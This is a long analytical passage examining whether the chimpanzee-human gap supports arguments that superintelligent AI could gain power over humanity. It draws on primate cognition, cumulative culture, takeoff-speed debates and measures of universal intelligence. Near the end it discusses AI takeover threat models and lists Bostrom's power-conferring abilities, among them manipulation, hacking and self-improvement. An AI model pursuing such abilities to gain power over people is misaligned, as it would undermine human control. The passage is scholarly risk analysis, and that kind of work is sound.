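In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli made their doubt that chimpanzees grasp relations between relations part of a general theory. They accept that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as one cup being larger than another, but argue that only humans also reason about the roles things play, whatever those things look like. A person can see that a general directs an army as a conductor directs an orchestra, although the two scenes look almost nothing alike. The lack of this ability would also explain why apes have trouble with grammar, hidden causes and others' beliefs.

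In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose that the new ability is thinking in mental symbols. Someone who sees eight squares alternating between red and blue can store "red, blue, four times" instead of eight separate colours, and can then use that short program inside a longer one. Dehaene and colleagues think people have several internal languages of this kind, for mathematics, music and shapes, and that these rely on different brain circuits from ordinary language. In *Human Singularity and Symbolic Tree Structures*, Dehaene accepts that other animals may represent sequences abstractly, but suggests that only humans build the nested, tree-like structures found in a sentence or an equation.

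By contrast, *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that humans simply process more information and share it better among memory, attention and learning. Tests of grammar and of reasoning about causes and beliefs all make heavy demands on memory, so an animal with less capacity would fail them all, even if it lacked no special ability. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Piantadosi calls the rival explanations "silver bullet" theories.

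The theories predict different patterns of failure. If capacity is the problem, apes should improve when a task gives them less to remember, and distracted people should make ape-like mistakes. If apes lack an ability, they should keep failing a task that involves an abstract relation and almost no memory, however long they practise.

The evidence so far is mixed. The bonobos' failure to learn the order of just two stimuli is hard for the capacity theory to explain, because by most estimates apes can hold two items in memory. A sense of geometry also seemed to set humans apart. The New York Times reported on an experiment in which baboons learned to pick the odd image out of a group, such as an apple among slices of watermelon, but did very badly when the images were regular polygons. People, including preschool children and Namibian adults with little schooling, find the task easier when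 the shapes are regular. The primatologist Frans de Waal found the results striking but said that apes would have to be tested before anyone could judge whether humans are unique. In 2025 Andreas Nieder's group reported that carrion crows also do better with more regular shapes, which makes it harder to treat a sense of geometry as uniquely human.

Stephen Ferrigno, working with Cantlon and Piantadosi, found in 2020 that rhesus monkeys can learn to arrange brackets in nested pairs. Children and adults did so spontaneously, but the monkeys needed extra training. The capacity theory predicts this pattern, although critics suspect that the monkeys used a simpler rule about order.

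The two theories may not be rivals. *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses the sequence ABAB to show how a difference of degree can become one of kind. Seeing that the pattern repeats requires holding four items in memory at once, so an animal that can hold only three will never notice it, however often it appears. Room for one more item would make a whole class of patterns recognizable. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, also raise the possibility that every ingredient of human thought exists in some other species, but only humans have them all together.

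Premise 2 is compatible with any of these theories, since all of them attribute the difference to the individual brain. The cultural account is a more serious challenge to the premise because it makes the individual brain only part of the cause.

### How culture accumulates

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this process to a ratchet. Someone improves a technique, perhaps by accident, and other people copy it closely enough that the improvement outlives its inventor. Their children learn the improved version as the normal way and can use their own ingenuity to improve it further.

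Apes seem to have most trouble with close copying. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a box, including some useless steps. When the box was transparent, making it clear which steps did nothing, the chimpanzees skipped those steps but the children still copied them. The chimpanzees' approach is more sensible with a plastic box, but copying every step is safer when preparing bitter manioc, a root eaten in the Amazon. Manioc releases cyanide unless the cook scrapes, grates and washes it over several days, so a cook who skips the steps that seem pointless will slowly poison the family.

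Lewis Dean and colleagues tested cumulative culture in 2012 with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. In five of eight groups of young children, at least two children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it, after some 30 hours with the box. The children taught each other, copied each other and shared their rewards, and the children who did more of this got further.

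Henrich worked out in 2004 how the number of learners affects the ratchet. In his model, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by α, but copies vary with a spread of β, so a few are better than the original. Average skill then changes each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N), so it rises only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). That takes about 83 learners for a technique whose α is five times β, and nearly 1,700 for one whose α is eight times β. Small groups can therefore keep simple techniques while losing difficult ones, even though nobody in them has become less intelligent.

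### Stranded explorers and lost techniques

Henrich's best-known cases are European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people there ate nardoo, a fern, and the explorers began to prepare it themselves. Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, and the explorers probably skipped the steps that destroy the enzyme. Both men died despite eating nardoo every day. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

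John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845 lost all 129 men in a region where Inuit families hunted. This case is less clear, because so large a party might have starved there even with Inuit skills. Both cases show that a human brain cannot quickly replace generations of local knowledge. The brain still matters, though, since King could learn from his hosts in a way no chimpanzee could have.

Whole communities can lose techniques too. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in north-west Greenland, and the survivors went without kayaks and bows for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them to make both again.

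Tasmania is the disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia around the end of the last Ice Age, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. The archaeologist Rhys Jones reported that bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago and that Tasmanians stopped eating fish. Henrich used his model to argue that the population had been too small to maintain its skills. The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that simple tools may have been all the Tasmanians needed. Others suggest that people used the bone points to work hides for warm clothing and needed them less as conditions changed. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is weak. Tasmania is therefore poor support for Henrich's model, but the ratchet does not depend on it.

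### What chimpanzees accumulate

Two studies from 2024 suggest that chimpanzees have a little cumulative culture. At a sanctuary in Zambia, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a machine that released peanuts if the user fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. In three months, none of them worked out how to use it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill after seeing it done. So chimpanzees can learn from each other a skill that they do not invent themselves. Alice Bridges and colleagues published an experiment the same week in which bumblebees did this too, which suggests that the ability alone does not lead very far.

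In the other study, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues used genetic data to trace past migration between populations of wild chimpanzees. They found that populations with closer links were more likely to share the most complex techniques, which require several tools in sequence. Simple techniques showed no such pattern. Female chimpanzees usually leave home to breed, so they may have carried the complex techniques with them. The evidence is a correlation, and nobody directly observed a technique improving.

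Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman concluded in 2024 that other animals also accumulate culture, but that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Human techniques have so far kept improving, while chimpanzee techniques stop improving after a few steps.

### Modern brains long before modern power

The strongest evidence for the cultural account is that brains reached modern size long before farming or industry began. *In the Light of Evolution* estimates from fossil skulls that Neanderthals had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the range of people today. The earliest known fossils of our species, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and already have braincases of modern size. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, in the last 4% of our species' history, and the Industrial Revolution began less than 300 years ago.

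Brains may have gone on changing in ways other than size. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the rounded shape of the modern braincase developed gradually, and reached its present form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The first farms appeared tens of thousands of years after that. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analysed rows of marks that hunter-gatherers in Central Europe carved more than 40,000 years ago. Statistically, the marks could carry about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform, which appeared some 35,000 years later and was the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia.

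Culture may also have helped the brain grow. Herculano-Houzel calculates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that the human line added need an extra 360. An ape on a raw diet would struggle to find time to eat that much more. She suggests that cooking, which people learn from each other, provided the extra energy. If she is right, brains and culture helped each other grow, and it makes little sense to ask which came first.

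### Brains, culture and the inference to AI

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, concludes from this history that people who use the ape comparison credit individual brains with what culture did. Humans differ from chimpanzees most strikingly in having symbolic language and a technology that keeps improving, and he thinks most of that change happened between early humans and people today. Separately, he thinks such a leap cannot happen twice. The writer David Chapman makes the same point about culture in a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, where he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years.

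Chapman overstates this. Long before farming, people had reached Australia and the Arctic, and many large animals died out after humans arrived, though scientists still argue about how much the climate contributed. But he is right about gorillas. Foragers lived in Central African forests for thousands of years without deciding the gorillas' future. Guns, roads and a world market in timber changed that, and the people who brought them had no better brains than the foragers.

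François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, arguing that human intelligence lies mostly in the books, tools and institutions of civilisation. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle would be just a hairless ape, and that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. If he is right, improving the brain alone could not make a mind far more powerful.

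Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had written that a brain is only one piece of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. Yudkowsky answered, "True of chimps; didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps." He compared the isolated children to animals raised in the dark, whose vision does not develop properly. He argued that evolution could rely on light and other people being present, so we cannot infer from the damage how much of the ability is stored outside the brain.

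Viki, a chimpanzee, grew up in a human home, and Kanzi, a bonobo, spent his life among researchers, but neither came close to learning what an ordinary child learns. Culture cannot explain that difference, because they were exposed to largely the same culture as a child.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI could absorb our culture or do without it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, began by learning from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and became stronger than AlphaGo after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the same could not happen with reasoning or science. It may be slower there, because a program can play millions of games of Go and get each result immediately, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. His point about absorbing culture is stronger. Language models learn from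 a large share of everything people have written, so they do not have to repeat the 300,000 years. But one participant in the forum discussion notes that the same programs would have achieved little in 1950, with no internet to learn from.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals had great influence. But he thinks that science speeds up because its results become tools for more science, and that a simulated population of average humans would also speed it up if it were large and fast enough. On this view, it is better to compare human civilisation with many machines that can share what they learn than to compare one human with one machine.

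In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection to the common argument that the step from chimpanzee to human shows a small change in a mind can suddenly produce enormous power. He argued that evolution was selecting chimpanzees' ancestors for survival and reproduction, and skill at technology or at accumulating culture did little for either. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once the skills began to help with survival and reproduction, evolution could make the changes quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should find the easy improvements early and progress in smaller steps.

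Christiano's argument makes the human case weak evidence that designed minds will improve suddenly, though developers may still overlook an ability that becomes useful only once it is well developed. The argument is less relevant to how capable those minds will eventually become.

The two halves of premise 2 have different explanations. Individual brains explain most of why apes fail to understand human affairs. A baby from 40,000 years ago, raised today, could presumably learn contract law, while a chimpanzee raised beside it could not. Human power over apes, however, required both brains and accumulated culture. Culture could not have accumulated without the human brain, but until it did, people with that brain left gorillas largely in charge of their own forests. Because the two causes worked together, neither can be assigned a separate share of that power. For the argument about AI, premise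 2 therefore has to mean that humans gained their power through an ability to build and use a growing stock of knowledge. A machine would threaten human control if it were much better at this, which a high score on tests of individual reasoning would not be enough to show.

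## Whether minds can be ranked on a single scale

Premise 3 is that minds can be ordered well enough for "far above humans" to mean something. Many people who accept it have in mind a picture that Yudkowsky made popular. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he writes that intelligence seems in everyday life to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because people deal only with other people. His own diagram puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. Bostrom printed a similar line in *Superintelligence*.

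Anyone who puts a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein on one line to model minds beyond ours assumes that minds have an order, that the distances between them mean something, and that the line continues past Einstein. The first assumption can be true without the second. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale, where each mineral can scratch those below it. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but in laboratory measurements corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond about four times as hard as corundum. The order is correct, but equal steps on the scale don't correspond to equal differences in hardness. If a ranking of minds were like that, it would make no sense to say that Einstein is closer to the village idiot than the village idiot is to a chimpanzee.

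Yudkowsky says his distances measure difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so he thinks they differ only by minor adjustments. But a chimpanzee has all three too, and the human brain looks largely like a scaled-up primate brain. Difference in design is also a poor guide to difference in ability. An octopus brain is far less like a human brain than a mouse brain is, but people don't infer from this that octopuses are less intelligent than mice.

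Yudkowsky puts inventions from science fiction, such as a planet-sized computer called a "Jupiter Brain", to the right of Einstein. He concedes that this is generalising from fictional evidence. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right. The line has no units, so neither of them could use it to show how far Einstein is from other people or how much room there is beyond him.

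### The ladder of nature

The idea behind the diagram goes back to Aristotle, who arranged living things from plants through simpler animals up to humans. Later writers called this the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. Comparative psychologists, who study how the minds of different species differ, kept using something like it long after Darwin. In 1958 Harry Harlow expected animals' success at learning problems to roughly match their positions on the "phylogenetic scale". In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman compared how fish, turtles, pigeons and rats learn, and classified their behaviour as fishlike or ratlike. Turtles behaved like rats on spatial problems but like fish on visual ones. Bitterman concluded that new ways of learning appear in a regular order as one climbs the scale.

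William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this approach in a 1969 paper on why comparative psychology had no theory. As Greenberg (1995) recounts in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, they called such comparisons capricious and objected that they do not follow real lines of descent, since rats, for example, are not descended from pigeons. Rats, cats, monkeys and humans have been evolving separately for millions of years. Dewey (2007) explains in an online textbook that putting them in a row wrongly suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, and that a smart monkey would think like a dull human.

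This criticism undermines one way of reading Yudkowsky's diagram. Humans did not evolve from chimpanzees, and both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they split. The step from chimpanzee to human is therefore not one that evolution took, so it can't be extended to the right like a trend.

We can rank living species by what they can do, even if none of them is descended from another. A cheetah, for example, is faster than a horse, and a horse is faster than a tortoise. Greenberg defends such a ranking for complexity, in which unrelated species can reach the same "grade" independently. Ethel Tobach and T. C. Schneirla proposed five levels, based on how flexible an animal's behaviour is. Greenberg would split the top level into three: primates without language, apes that have learned some language, and humans. Greenberg also quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould,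 who in 1976 called the usual series from fish to human in brain research "valid and valuable" despite its "inevitably subjective basis".

The choice of which abilities to grade is subjective, and this is a bigger problem than Gould's remark suggests. A scheme with a separate grade for language will put humans at the top, but one with a grade for echolocation would put bats and dolphins there. Greenberg mentions brain size relative to body size as an objective alternative, but that measure ranks capuchin monkeys far above gorillas.

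Psychologists still disagree about whether to rank species. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticizes the idea that a general intelligence varies by degree across species, but says it is still the dominant view in the field. *In what sense are dogs special?* notes a revival of interest in ranking species, but instead of ranking dogs, it compares them with other animals in light of their ancestry and way of life. Euan Macphail claimed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reviews that claim and agrees with a critic who said that nobody can justifiably say whether such differences exist without an agreed definition that provides a scale. It recommends comparing specific abilities instead.

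### Many abilities, and the centre fielder

If only specific abilities can be compared, perhaps nothing is smarter than anything else overall. In a 2017 essay, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He objects that people such as Bostrom depict intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels. He says there is no scientific evidence for ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He probably overstates what squirrels can do, but Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, is a good example of the same kind. It hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later.

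The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. He leaves open whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but argues that "smarter" would still have meaning if there were many. He gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because they are far better at each skill.

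Felten's example is a case of dominance, in which one mind is at least as good as another at every ability considered and better at some. The two can be ranked without adding up their scores, so nobody has to decide how much each ability counts. The example also gives "far above" a meaning without a single scale, since one performer can be far better than another at each skill.

A reader commented that people know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, but have no such list for intelligence. The objection is serious because dominance depends on the list. If it includes remembering the locations of thousands of buried seeds, humans do not dominate nutcrackers. With a long enough list, nearly every mind would be best at something and hardly any would dominate another. Felten's reply refutes Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless, but someone still has to say which abilities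 belong on the list and why.

Kelly also argues that no mind could be better than humans at everything. Engineers cannot optimise every feature of a design at once, he says, so a general-purpose mind will be worse at each task than a specialist. He adds that, after 200 years of industry, machines run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine outdoes an average person at everything.

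Designs with the same resources do face these trade-offs, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, while a computer can fill a warehouse. A modern phone takes better pictures than the dedicated digital cameras of the 1990s, even though it also plays music and gives directions. A general system can also pass a problem to a specialist, as a person does with a calculator. Kelly's argument is good reason to expect that the best chess player of a given size will do nothing but play chess, but it has little bearing on whether a much larger system could outdo humans at everything they do.

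### Arbitrary weights and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, offer a more careful version of Kelly's objection. They reject the linear model of intelligence, in which all minds can be ranked at least roughly from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, so intelligence has a great many dimensions.

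To reduce a system's abilities to one number, someone would have to divide tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, score the system on each and combine the scores. The formula might include a penalty for doing very badly at something important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every such formula is arbitrary. "Model X" might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

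Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be unprincipled to avoid this problem by counting only the tasks that matter to humans. They ask why apes shouldn't be the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling". Humans can work towards their goals only in a narrow range of places, and would achieve very little in the deep sea or the Earth's crust.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds humans at some things and falls well short at others. They call this pattern "strange intelligence". Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that recognised the original badly misidentifies the altered version. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such programs respond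 consistently to features of the image that people can't see, so the mistakes are not random. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that one absurd mistake does not show that an AI system is unintelligent overall, nor does a high IQ score show the opposite.

The argument against a single scale is strongest when applied to the idea of a "human level". Bostrom describes a machine that starts far below humans, reaches parity with an individual human, then matches all of humanity combined, and finally far surpasses it. To say when the machine reaches parity, we would have to weigh what it does better against what people do better, and different weights would give different dates.

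The argument is much weaker when the differences between minds are large. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the best AI was far below humans "on any reasonable metric". If every reasonable metric gives the same ranking, it doesn't matter that the choice between them is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves grant that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either, because it requires a mind to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest.

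How often different metrics rank minds the same way depends partly on whether minds that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which has to be measured. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect savant systems to remain much more likely than a superintelligence, but this is a forecast and does not follow from the weights being arbitrary. Schneider does not find the prospect of savants reassuring, and warns that people who expect AI to become just like us before it surpasses us might be caught off guard.

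### Whether some learners are more general than others

In his essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet raises a more radical objection, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose a player sees the first two of three coin tosses and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences, and each opening pair is followed by heads in one and tails in another, so any rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight. If all eight are equally likely, a brilliant statistician will do no better on average than someone who always guesses heads.

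In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but argues that it doesn't matter in practice because our world is full of patterns. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which can estimate a coin's chance of heads from the tosses so far. After four heads and no tails, the rule still gives tails a one in six chance. He compares it with a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance, and with a person who looks for patterns.

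Suppose that each of them always bets on the outcome it thinks more likely. After a few hundred tosses to learn from, they would be right about this often:

| Share of correct guesses | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Fair coin | Heads, tails, tails, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: heads 73% likely | 73% | 7% | 50% | 33% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 50% | 67% |
| Person looking for patterns | 73% | 93% | 50% | 100% |

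The fixed rule has a slight advantage at first with the 73% coin, because it starts with the right probability. Once Laplace's rule has caught up, it does at least as well as the fixed rule on every sequence and much better on two. The person also notices the repeating pattern, while Laplace's rule only picks up that a third of the tosses are heads. Beyond the person, Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer could run, which considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours the simpler ones. He describes the result as an "informal ordering" from less general learners to more general ones.

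Someone could build a device that always produces the opposite of what Laplace's rule predicts, and the rule would then be wrong every time. So the ordering is valid only for the kinds of problem that tend to arise in our world. This restriction does not undermine the ape comparison, because humans, gorillas and any future AI live in the same world. More importantly, Yudkowsky claims only that learners can be ranked when the gaps between them are large enough. If each of two learners spots patterns that the other misses, neither is more general, and this is roughly how Chilson and Schwitzgebel see humans and AI.

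### A universal measure and its reference machine

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After collecting definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

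Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is anything that takes in observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.

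K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so it is small for simple environments. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its weighted rewards and lies between 0 and 1.

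Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight in their formula because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated rule also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor, and without it Legg and Hutter lose their reason for giving simple environments more weight.

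Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward would rank above it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, ranks at the top. No computer could run AIXI or exactly calculate K, the Kolmogorov complexity that the measure uses to weight environments. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, and suggest that they may not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The measure is a single scale in principle, but nobody has used it to place a human or an ape.

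The scale also depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, which has nothing to do with the agents. The machine sets the language the programs are written in, and this affects their length. A language with a built-in command for chess, for example, could describe the game in a few bits. Switching machines changes K by no more than some fixed number of bits, but a change of only 20 bits can multiply or divide a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change the order of agents, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent ones as long as the machines were simple.

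Hutter later helped to prove how large the effect can be, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). Leike and Hutter consider an environment in which an agent whose first move is, say, left gets the highest reward forever, and one whose first move is right gets nothing. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that goes left then scores above 0.999 and every agent that goes right scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere. If AIXI, built for the original machine, goes right, it ranks among the least intelligent agents. Conversely, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

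They also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If agent A does better than agent B in some environment, there must be a first situation in which the two act differently. We can describe an environment that leads both to that situation, and from then on gives full reward to any agent that acts as B does and none to any other. B does better there, so A does not dominate it. This is a mathematical form of the problem that Felten's reader raised, since a list of every possible challenge always includes some that favour the weaker agent.

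Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and on more ordinary machines a good learner would presumably outrank Deep Blue every time. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily machines can simulate each other, but found that the method gives no answer. We could require the machine to have a short description on some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Choosing a reference machine therefore raises the same difficulty as choosing between Model X and Model Y. The ape comparison can avoid this difficulty if we give up on ranking minds across all possible worlds, since an agent's power in this world does not depend on how it would do in a world designed to punish it for turning right.

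### A worked example

Invented scores show when the choice of weights matters and when it doesn't. Suppose that someone tests a chimpanzee, a human and an AI system on five abilities, each marked out of 100:

| | Movement | Dealing with people | Long projects | Language | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 90 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| Human | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
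| AI system | 20 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 95 | 63 |

The chimpanzee is best at movement, the human at dealing with people and at long projects, and the AI system at language and mathematics, so none of the three is better than another at everything.

Still, if all combinations of the five weights are equally likely, the human scores higher than the chimpanzee about 99% of the time. The chimpanzee can score higher only if movement counts for more than 60% of the total. It is therefore reasonable to call the human more capable overall, even though the chimpanzee is better at movement.

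The order of the human and the AI system depends much more on how the abilities are weighted. With equal weights, the human leads 70 to 63. If mathematics counts for 40%, language for 30% and the other abilities for 10% each, the AI system leads 78 to 66. A nursing home might reasonably prefer the first weighting and a software company the second. With random weights, the human would score higher about 72% of the time, which is too little agreement to call either one smarter.

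Now suppose developers improve the AI system where it is weakest. When its score for movement rises from 20 to 60, its average becomes 71 and it passes the human on equal weights. The human still comes out ahead with about 49% of weightings. When the AI system's score for long projects rises from 50 to 80, that share falls to about 21%. When its score for dealing with people also rises from 60 to 80, it equals the human on three abilities and beats the human on two, so it dominates, and no weighting puts the human ahead.

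People could disagree about when this system reached human level. Someone who cares most about mathematics and language would say it did so before any of the improvements, while someone who cares only about dealing with people would say it did so at the last step. But they would have to agree that by the end it was at least as capable as the human, even if they disagreed about whether ten points in language are worth ten points in mathematics.

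### The abilities that confer power

Even at the end, neither the AI system nor the human is better than the chimpanzee at everything, because the chimpanzee still moves better. Real chimpanzees also climb far better than people do, but humans decide what happens to them. An AI system could have the same kind of power over humans without being better at everything, and the few things people still did better would not protect them.

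The argument therefore requires superiority only in the abilities that confer power, not a full ranking of minds. The history of humans and apes suggests that building and using a growing stock of knowledge is one such ability. Bostrom lists six in *Superintelligence*: strategy, persuasion and manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money, and improving one's own intelligence. People can dispute the entries, but the list is not arbitrary in the way a list of all mental abilities would be, because each entry is included for helping a mind get its way when others resist.

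A system could be dangerous even if it surpassed humans in far fewer abilities. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) compares an imaginary system that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains with a savant that beats them in only two. He argues that the savant is the more urgent danger, because a malicious person could use it to design a deadly microbe. He notes that Stalin's brain was not superintelligent but was connected to the Soviet security services. Sotos is right that a system with one or two exceptional abilities could help to cause a catastrophe. But deciding what happens to another species for generations, as humans do with gorillas, takes a wider range of abilities, because those in charge must keep dealing with new problems.

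An AI system's unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses matters most when a weakness affects one of the abilities behind power. Some weaknesses are easy to get around. Humans are poor climbers, but they have chainsaws and helicopters, and an AI system that could not handle objects might pay people to do it. A more serious weakness would be losing track of its aim after an hour. A system with that weakness would fail at almost anything that takes a year, however good it was at mathematics, and its average score might hide the problem.

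For the ape comparison, a mind is far above humans if it is far better at the abilities that give it power and has no weakness that cancels the advantage. Researchers can test for this by measuring one ability at a time, without ranking all minds on a single scale.

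## Evidence for a general ability in animals and in AI systems

The more closely mental abilities correlate, the less a ranking of minds tends to depend on which abilities are compared. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability lies behind the pattern. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in mice, monkeys, apes and language models, mostly using versions of factor analysis, the method Spearman invented.

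### From test scores to a general factor

Suppose a large group of people take a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a puzzle test. A researcher converts every score into a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. Each test then has a variance of 1, and the three variances add up to 3. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights alone could increase the variance.

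Say that each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The three tests then deserve equal weights of 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is (3 + 6 × 0.5)/3 = 2. That is two thirds of the total, so the researcher would report that one component explains 67% of the variance. (Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper first sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to its own test.)

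For k tests with an average correlation of r, the first principal component explains roughly (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. Even if the tests are uncorrelated, this share is 1/k, or a third for three tests and a tenth for ten. A percentage of explained variance therefore means little without the number of tests.

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor does not have to come from a general ability. If the mind contained 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on 50 of them at random, any two tests would share about 25, giving a correlation of 25/50 = 0.5. This matches the correlations in the example above, even though this mind has no general ability.

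A factor found within one species also can't be used to rank two species. Suppose three birds score 70, 80 and 90 for remembering places, and 20, 30 and 40 for learning new rules. Three monkeys score 20, 30 and 40 for places, and 70, 80 and 90 for rules. Within each species the two abilities are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation in scores. But across all six animals the correlation is −0.81, and both species have the same average, 55. The factor identifies the best bird and the best monkey but gives no reason to rank either species above the other. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that a general factor is a property of the population tested, and does not measure how general any one member's abilities are.

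### Comparisons between primate species

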